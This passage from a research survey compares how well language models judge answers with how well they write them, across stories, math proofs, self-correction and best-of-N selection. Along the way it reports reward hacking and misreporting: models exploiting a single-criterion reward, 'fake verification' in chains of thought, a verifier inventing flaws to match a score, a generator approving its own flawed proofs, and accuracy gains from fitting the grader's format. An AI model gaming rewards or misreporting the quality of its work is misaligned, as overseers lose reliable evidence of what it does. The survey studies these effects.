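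The average of 53.9% suggests a weak ability to judge rather than none, although the paper calls it indistinguishable from chance. A judge that scored 53.9% on 1,800 pairs would be more than three standard errors above 50%. The abstract also reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring, but only one of the three reached this, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%.

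Models agreed more often with ordinary readers than with experts. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with readers' preferences on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers 73% of the time, and reward models trained on such preferences agreed 78% of the time. The stories differ from those in the other tests, so these results suggest but don't prove that models share the taste of general readers more than that of experts.

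Judges that give scores can also give nearly every story the same score. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares ratings by people and by a model of 100 human stories and 100 stories by five models on 11 qualities. People rated the human and AI stories similarly for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, while the model judge gave them 4.90 and 5.00. The judge gave every AI story full marks on six qualities, including creativity and originality, so a model could not use those scores to pick out its best stories.

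The judge's scores varied on the human stories, but their rank correlation with people's scores was only 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Another judge was too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model rated only three of 300 plots both logical and original, though half were creative, so its accuracy was 51%.

### Splitting one judgment into several

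A judge asked which of two stories is better must decide how much plot, style and originality should count. A **rubric**, or list of criteria, replaces that question with narrower ones, such as whether events follow logically and whether the dialogue sounds natural.

Some questions about open-ended writing are nearly factual, and models answer them well. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) includes questions such as whether a story is complete, follows its prompt and belongs to a given genre. On 100 samples, people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and a model judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which tests how well texts meet specific requirements, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge scored 93.6 on correlation with the reference ranking, compared with 95.7 for human annotators.

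Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for asking about one criterion at a time. Suppose originality counts for a share α of an overall verdict. When two stories are close, the overall verdict provides α² times as much information about their difference in originality as a direct question would. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is 1/169 as much. However, asking about each criterion separately takes 13 questions instead of one, and the calculation assumes that the judge is as sensitive to differences in originality as to differences in overall quality.

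Judges often agree no more on narrow criteria than on overall quality. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), model judges agreed with each other on 76.7% of overall preferences and 76.5% of verdicts on 87 narrower attributes. Agreement rose to 81.0% only for 20 attributes selected because the judges handled them consistently. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people graded 30 Korean essays and agreed more on the total score than on creativity or natural phrasing, perhaps because differences on single criteria cancel out in a total.

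A rubric also leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of, and how the parts work together. A story can have a coherent plot, believable characters and vivid settings and still be dull. Adding "originality" to the rubric doesn't make originality easy to judge, as the comedians' disagreement suggests. It also depends on what else people have written, and a judge that sees two stories can only compare those two.

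### Training on a model's own comparisons

Motwani and colleagues used a rubric and reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on its own judgments. The model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.

The rubric has 13 criteria. Training starts with one, how well the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. Plot coherence and character depth come next, and originality comes last. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half. For example, when character depth is added, it counts for half, and prompt-following and plot coherence count for a quarter each.

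The schedule is meant to change the target before the model learns to exploit it. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, the score on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

The table shows how often a grader preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. The comparison method scored each story against the whole rubric at once.

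| Test | Grader | Whole rubric at once | Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench | GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing Bench v3 | GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing Bench v3 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing Bench v3 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |
| 500 pairs from several sources | three people | not tested | 70.5% |

Other models therefore did most of the grading, and their results weren't always consistent. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons but scored them slightly lower than the original model's on its own rubric, 40.0 against 40.8.

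The human result is the best evidence that the model's judgments were informative. The three annotators were professionals with some experience of creative writing, and their agreement on overall preference was κ = 0.548. They may not have had the expertise of those in the MFA studies, and general readers had liked prompted AI text much more than MFA writers did. The model also had help from people, who wrote the 13 criteria, several of which match qualities that the tests cover.

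Most of the gain on FictionBench seems to come from comparing stories rather than from the schedule. Comparing stories on the whole rubric, without a schedule, won 69.6% of the time, while the schedule with absolute scores won 55.7%. Three random orders of the criteria won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the carefully chosen order wasn't important.

The pattern was different on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria for each answer. The method raised the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for scoring the whole rubric at once. The schedule with absolute scores raised it almost as much, by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that criteria such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects are easy to score directly, so comparing two answers adds little.

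### Measuring a gap without an answer key

A training gain is only indirect evidence of a generation-verification gap. Motwani and colleagues also tested the gap directly by having the original model pick the best of several stories it had written. Its pick beat a single attempt even when it had only two stories to choose from, and the advantage grew with more candidates and with a larger model. But GPT-5.2 was the only grader in this test. GPT-4 was likewise the only grader of the MT-Bench answers, where selection seldom helped.

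A model grader may share the judge's preferences, unlike the programs that grade judges on puzzles. Suppose a judge always picks the more polished of two stories, the grader prefers polish 80% of the time, and readers don't care about it. The experiment would show a win rate of 80%, although readers would see no improvement. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found signs of such shared preferences in judgments of literature reviews. Two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they often disagreed with experts. Agreement between three model graders is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

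Noise is a smaller problem, but it makes some comparisons uncertain. A run of FictionBench compares 40 pairs of stories and asks GPT-5.2 about each pair seven times. The repeats reduce the randomness of the grader's answers but add no new stories. A win rate of 70% therefore has a standard error of about seven points, larger than the four-point gap between the full method and comparisons without a schedule.

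A cleaner test is to have expert writers compare the text a model picked with a random one from the same batch. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu did this with their trained judge. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both fine-tuned to edit, each produced 20 edits of their own drafts, and the judge picked one. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random edit and the judge's pick, with three writers ranking each set. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. Experts preferred the text the judge scored higher 55% of the time when the two scores differed by at most half a point, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

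Selection can therefore improve writing by experts' standards. But this judge had been trained on experts' edits, and the untrained models did worse than chance on the LAMP paragraphs, so the result doesn't show that a model can do the same without that training.

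## Checking long proofs, and the effect of reasoning training

Stories have no answer key, but many competition mathematics problems have a single number as the answer. Developers train reasoning models on such problems by having a program compare the model's number with the correct one. Mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, but a theorem can have many proofs, so a program can't mark one written in ordinary prose by comparing it with a reference. Checking proofs therefore tests whether a model that learned to reach right answers also learned to recognise a sound argument.

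### What a reward for final answers teaches

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several chains of thought for the same problem. A chain that ends in the right answer earns 1 and any other chain earns 0. Training then makes the successful chains more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each chain with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

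If three of eight chains are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training doesn't reward checking directly, but it does reward correct answers that checking makes possible. The model that gave 23 as the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers adding up to 69 would have earned the reward if it had added 23, 25 and 27, got 75, and gone back to find 21. Training therefore makes that kind of check more common, which improves generation. Judging might improve too, because the same check works on somebody else's answer, and because a model that solves more problems can judge more answers by solving the problem itself and comparing.

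There are also reasons to expect judging to lag behind. All the tokens in a chain share its advantage, so an empty check that approves a right answer is reinforced as much as one that caught a mistake. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such empty checks "fake verification". The reward also never depends on a verdict, so training doesn't penalise a model for accepting a wrong answer. And bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, and a program that compares final answers will reward it.

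In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. They conclude that models had no generation-verification gap for proofs written in prose, and that the gap would have to be created through training.

### Marking proofs step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models find such flaws. They took 80 problems from ten recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. After they discarded badly formatted solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total. A team of 52 mathematically trained annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree, marked every step. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63.

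A judge can often assess a single step locally, from the step itself and the statements it relies on. Suppose a proof has to show that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. If n = 3k, the middle factor is divisible by 3.
3. If n = 3k + 1, the first factor is divisible by 3.
4. So n³ − n is always divisible by 3.

Each of the first three steps takes a line of algebra to confirm. The proof fails because it leaves out the case n = 3k + 2, but no step contains that mistake. The annotators' rule for such proofs was to mark the conclusion as wrong, since they had no other error to mark. A judge can reject a proof after finding one unsupported step, but to accept it, the judge has to confirm every step and check that nothing is missing.

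Judges sometimes missed omissions of this kind. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. It also accepted an argument by Claude Sonnet 4 that ignored one of the possible cases.

A step was labeled wrong if it built on an earlier wrong step, even when its own reasoning was sound. A judge that misses the first mistake is therefore likely to misjudge the steps that depend on it, much as a judge of a plan makes errors after losing track of the state.

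The table gives results, in percent, for eight of the 29 judges. The last two columns follow from the published rates, which also imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely right.

| Judge | Long reasoning | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | All steps judged correctly | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 94.4 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 88.2 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 69 |
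| gpt-oss-120B | yes | 94.5 | 61.7 | 80.8 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 97.5 | 43.7 | 74.9 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 90.3 | 47.6 | 72.4 | 38 |
| Kimi K2 | no | 96.0 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 98.2 | 14.1 | 63.0 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 98.4 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 24 |
| Accepting everything | | 100 | 0 | 58.1 | 21 |

Nearly all the judges accepted more than 85% of the correct steps, and they differed mainly in how many incorrect steps they caught. The weakest judges accepted almost every step, whereas GPT-4 tended to reject graph colourings.

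By the filtering measure, GPT-5's gain was from 21% to 78%. Some of that could come from recognising a weaker model's work, because only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely right, and rejecting all of them would by itself raise the share to 30%. Rejecting solutions to the hardest problems could add more. The gain on any one problem is therefore probably smaller, but GPT-5 clearly recognised many sound proofs.

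GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but caught only 79% of the wrong steps. It could reject more solutions than steps because a flawed solution contained about five wrong steps on average, and flagging any one of them is enough to reject it. Finding the first mistake is harder. GPT-5's step labels located it correctly in about 68% of the flawed solutions, so many correct rejections would have pointed the writer to the wrong step.

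### Verification rates and solve rates

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models that wrote the solutions judge its own. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that were right (the solve rate) with the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the annotators' (the verification rate). The verification rate was consistently higher for all three models and fell below the solve rate on only a few problems. They take this to suggest that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it, and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

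The comparison favours judging, though. With s for the solve rate, a for the share of right steps accepted and c for the share of wrong steps rejected,

verification rate = s × a + (1 − s) × c.

A judge that accepts everything has a = 1 and c = 0, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. A judge's verification rate exceeds the solve rate if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Over the whole set, even Llama 3.3 70B had a verification rate of 61.4% against a solve rate of 58.1%, although it accepted nine in ten wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues' main results also give some reason to doubt that weaker models can serve as verifiers, because judges that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher.

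Judging their own work affected the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the right steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may have missed its own mistakes because they were harder to spot, not because it was lenient towards itself. Both models found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to catch.

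The kind of training a judge had also mattered. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by whether the step could still lead to the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this differs from whether the step is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on an older test with easier problems, most of which have a single answer. On Hard2Verify it scored 37.3, below the 50 that random guessing would score under the paper's definition.

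### Training a model only to judge

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether learning to solve problems teaches a model to judge solutions, and whether learning to judge teaches it to solve problems. They trained two copies each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. One copy was rewarded for correct final answers. The other wrote solutions, which a program labelled by comparing their answers with the key, and was rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution was right.

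The researchers gave the judging copy equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. They also left out questions on which every attempt had failed. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, average answer length, and accuracy at judging a different model's solutions.

| Model | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Solutions judged correctly |
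|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | no further training | | | 45.6% |
| | generate | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| | judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | no further training | | | 59.8% |
| | generate | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| | judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | no further training | | | 64.5% |
| | generate | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| | judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to generate, and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves generation but learning to generate doesn't improve judging. The second conclusion has weaker support than the first, because only the two smaller models fit it. In the 7B model, generation training raised judging scores by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on judging itself.

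Matching generation training also required only a small improvement from the smallest model. On MATH-500, a majority vote among 32 answers was right on 52.2% of problems before training, 54.2% after generation training, and 55.2% after training to judge.

One explanation for the transfer is that both tasks use the same skill. To decide whether "21" is right without a key, a model usually has to work through the problem, so rewarding right verdicts also rewards chains of thought that solve it. The judge may then be solving the problem and comparing its answer with the one given. Razin and colleagues' small model, by contrast, learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly but couldn't produce one. It scored answers without writing any reasoning, so its training had no chain of thought to improve, and checking a given cycle doesn't require finding one. The two tasks therefore seem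 most likely to share a skill when solving the problem is the natural way to judge the answer. Proofs only partly fit, since a judge that finds its own proof still has to read the other one.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better checking, which lets the model skip needless checks. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to judge recovered from these more often than the other two copies. But the shorter answers may have reduced accuracy on harder problems. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a hard American math contest, the 7B judge used about a fifth as many tokens as the generator and solved 11.7% of the problems, while the generator solved 18.1%. On the easier MATH-500, the judge gave shorter answers and solved more problems than the generator, 74.7% against 70.9%.

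Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best results. Compared with generation training alone, it raised average accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7% for the 1.5B model, from 28.5% to 29.4% for the 3B model and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the 7B model. An earlier method, which mixed both objectives in every training step, helped only the smallest model. All these models are small by current standards, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds for larger ones or outside mathematics.

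### Training a prover and a verifier together

DeepSeekMath-V2 applies joint training to proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score s, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − s|.

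A verifier can still get this reward if it invents a flaw in a proof that is bad for another reason, because it predicts the right score. GPT-4 did something similar when it rejected impossible plans for false reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier predicted scores.

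The proof generator started from the verifier's weights. Before further training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then rewarded it for a proof and an assessment of that proof together:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

The quality of the self-assessment is its accuracy in predicting the proof's score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, while the same proof with an honest account of its flaws earns up to 0.24. A perfect proof that the model recognises as perfect earns up to 1. The model therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

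As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. In the last two rounds of training, a program produced all the labels. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier confirmed or dismissed each reported flaw. A proof with enough confirmed flaws got the low score, and a proof in which no analysis found a real flaw got a 1. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof gets a 1 and the verifier learns to accept that kind of mistake.

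Repeated analyses are useful here because one confirmed flaw is enough to reject a proof. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is under one in a million. A majority vote among the same 64 would nearly always accept the proof. This may be why Pandit and colleagues got no real gain from majority votes among up to 16 quick verdicts by gpt-oss-20B. But accepting a proof only if no analysis reports a flaw can reject many correct proofs. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, a correct proof passes all 64 only about 4% of the time. For it to pass half the time, that chance must be about 1%.

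In its highest-compute mode, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematical experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 of 120 points, and the best human scored 90.

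DeepSeek's model didn't fully solve four of these 24 problems, and for those it typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This is the clearest sign of a model judging proofs better than it writes them, but it comes from only four problems. Other results rely on the model's own verifier, which graded a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. The generator had been trained to satisfy an earlier version of that verifier. The hardest IMO-level problems were still difficult for the model in late 2025.

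### Which ability rose more

Studies that switch long reasoning on and off in one model have rarely measured both generation and judging on the same task. High reasoning effort doubled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on competition problems and removed four-fifths of its errors, the largest gain in generation so far in this report.

Pandit and colleagues compared judging at different effort levels, using the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. From low to high effort, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score, and gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms. Low effort already includes some reasoning, so the two comparisons don't start from the same point. Other judging results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 was much better than its non-reasoning counterpart at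 finding unfaithful sentences, but not meaningfully better at finding violations in code. Newer models are also better at checking plans.

Generation therefore probably improved more than judging, although the evidence comes from different tasks. This would also explain why Lu and colleagues found that newer models gain less than older ones from judging their own answers.

In a few results, generation has become better than judging. Training Qwen2.5 3B to solve problems lowered its accuracy as a judge by 4.6 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at high effort, the forward check that Zou and colleagues tested made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. For the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model trained to generate, adding its own verdicts to a majority vote lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on Minerva, a set of science problems, and by 1.2 on MATH-500. For the copy trained to judge, adding verdicts did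 not lower accuracy on Minerva and raised it by 1.2 points on MATH-500.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Contest proofs run to a page or two, and experts can settle disputes by consulting official solutions. Research proofs are longer and have no official solutions. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

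On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and a typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results also had a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

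OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A judge can find a local mistake like a wrong sign by reading one step, but somebody has to read that step among hundreds of manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said that it had found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative said that about half of the results had been published without full verification.

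Separating correct proofs from wrong ones is harder when most attempts fail. If a model solved 400 of 4,000 problems, a judge that accepted only 1% of the wrong proofs would still let 36 through. Lean avoids this because it accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement, though mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Formalising can also be quick compared with finding a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. In an earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, every result came with a Lean proof.

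Without a formal proof, specialists have to do the checking. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the unformalised proofs.

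## Improving a model with its own judgments, task by task

People and proof checkers can examine only part of what models now write, so developers also try to improve models with the models' own judgments. A model can criticise its draft and write a new one, or write several answers and select the one it judges best. Developers can also train the model on the answers it selected, which makes it more likely to write such answers at the first attempt.

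A model can improve from its own judgments only if they contain information about quality that it isn't already using to generate answers. If a judge scores each answer by how often the model writes it, picking the highest score is just majority voting, and the judge adds nothing beyond the vote. Checking a proposed root of an equation by substitution does add information.

Revision also puts right answers at risk. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

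accuracy after revision = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

Revision therefore helps only if r/s is greater than p/(1 − p). If a model is right half the time, it only has to repair wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones, but if it is right 95.5% of the time, the repair rate has to be more than 21 times the spoiling rate.

### Revising dialogue, code and mathematics

Self-Refine, the revision method that *CORE* tested on puzzles, requires no further training. For a dialogue response, the model might give its own draft a low score for informativeness, then add detail. In the original 2023 experiments, the method scored 5 to 40 points higher than direct answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as dialogue, and up to 13 points higher on code with OpenAI's Codex. It did not help on GSM8K word problems, where the models struggled to spot their mistakes and improved only when they got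 feedback based on the correct answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined this use of the correct answer in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who tested newer models on plans.) Their model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

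| Model | Task | First answer | Stopped when right | Model decides, round 1 | Model decides, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

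Stopping at the right answer sets s to zero, so accuracy can only rise, even if the model learns nothing from its reviews. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had picked an untried option at random each round, two rounds would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its score to 87.9%. It reached 89.7%, so elimination could explain nearly all of the gain.

When the models decided for themselves, accuracy never rose. GPT-3.5 must have changed about half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA to wrong ones in the first round. GPT-4 answered only 200 GSM8K questions and initially got nine wrong, so it had little room to improve. After the first round, it had 17 wrong.

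The size of the loss depended on the model and the prompt. With three review prompts, Llama-2 70B chat's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0%, a loss of one to three questions out of 200. GPT-4 Turbo therefore showed no gain, but its loss was too small to be clear evidence of harm.

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to poor judging. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed an answer, it turned a right one wrong more often than it corrected a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and asking the model to review its answer may itself push it to pick a different one.

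Some of Self-Refine's gains came from instructions that people had written into the feedback prompts. In one task, the model had to write a text using all the concepts on a list, and the feedback prompt described this task more fully than the first prompt did. With these prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's score from 44.0 to 67.0 in the original study and from 53.0 to 61.1 when Huang and colleagues reran it. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

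Revision also takes extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more answers. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's answers to GSM8K questions. With nine responses per question, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy and the vote 88.2%. A vote among three answers reached 82.5%.

The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because neither shows a gain on word problems unless the model gets help from the answer key. The experiments also graded responses differently. Dialogue has no answer key, so the Self-Refine experiments relied on the preferences of people and of GPT-4, which can favor a more detailed response even if it is no more accurate. But a self-judging loop can also improve results that are graded mechanically, as GPT-4's did on Blocksworld.

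The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* links successful self-correction to reliable external feedback and to large-scale fine-tuning. Both give the model information that a prompt to recheck its answer does not.

### Selecting the best of N answers

Selection can't spoil an answer that the model has already written, but its gain depends on how closely the judge's scores follow true quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple rule for the case where scores and quality are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve. Let G be an answer's true quality and P the judge's score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of N independent answers, then

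expected gain = ρ × (expected gain of a perfect judge).

To prove this, we write quality as a part that the judge sees and a part that it doesn't:

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is random and independent of P. The judge chooses by P alone, so the average Z of its choice is zero. That leaves ρ times the highest of N scores. A perfect judge's score is the true quality, so it gains the full expected maximum.

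Suppose a model's answers to a prompt average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of eight answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a perfect judge gives an average of 74.2 points. A judge with ρ = 0.5 gives half that gain, for an average of 67.1. Here are the expected gains in points for other numbers of answers.

| Answers | Perfect judge | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
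|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 4.7 |

Generating more answers is an inefficient way to make up for a weak judge. The judge with ρ = 0.5 would need about 270 answers to match a perfect judge with eight. Reddy M and Karmakar also give an approximation for large N, N^(1/ρ²), which would put the number at 4,096, but they warn that it greatly overstates the number when N is small.

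As with filtering, the correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. The quality of real answers also doesn't have to follow a bell curve, since many are simply right or wrong. Selection depends on the few answers with the highest scores, and a judge may make different mistakes on those than on the rest.

Reddy M and Karmakar found such a case in a small programming task. The candidates were short sequences of arithmetic operations, and the judge was a simple statistical model that looked only at which operations appeared and in what order. A random candidate matched the target on 8% of the test inputs. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by running them raised this to 83%. The judge's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, falling to 10% at 2,048, while the score it gave them kept rising. A larger pool was more likely to include a bad program that the judge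 rated highly.

The researchers then used language models to judge programs for two sets of Python problems and checked their picks against unit tests. As the number of candidates grew, the weaker judge's picks fell further behind the best available programs, while a stronger judge's picks fell behind significantly less. Telling a model to mislead the judge did not raise the model's scores. The gap came only from selection, which favored ordinary programs that the judge overrated.

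The correlation between the judges' scores and the test results was only about 0.12, yet with 32 candidates the judges' picks reached 74% of the quality of the tests' picks. The 74% does not refute the rule, because it compares total quality rather than the gain from selection, and even a random pick reaches a high percentage if most candidates are right. A revised rule that uses rank correlation and the actual distribution of quality predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

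### Training on the selected answers

After training on its selected answers, a model should write at the first attempt what it previously needed a judge to find. Song and colleagues show that accuracy then rises by at least

gap − ε,

where the gap is the gain from filtering and ε limits how far the trained model's accuracy can be from that of the filtered answers. With a gap of three points and an ε of one, the model gains at least two.

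They repeated this process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote solutions, judged them with a short justification and a yes/no verdict, and trained on the solutions it accepted. The gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. When the 7B model judged with a single word instead, its gap was close to zero after one round.

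Accuracy alone would have overstated how well the process worked. After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their filtered answers had, but only because they had learned to put the answer in the format the grader required. The extra gain disappeared under a grader that accepted other formats.

The 7B model's answers also became less diverse. Song and colleagues measured how many questions the model solved at least once in k attempts. For small k, this number rose from round to round, as expected if the model is improving. For large k, it fell, so the trained model no longer solved some questions that the original model had occasionally solved.

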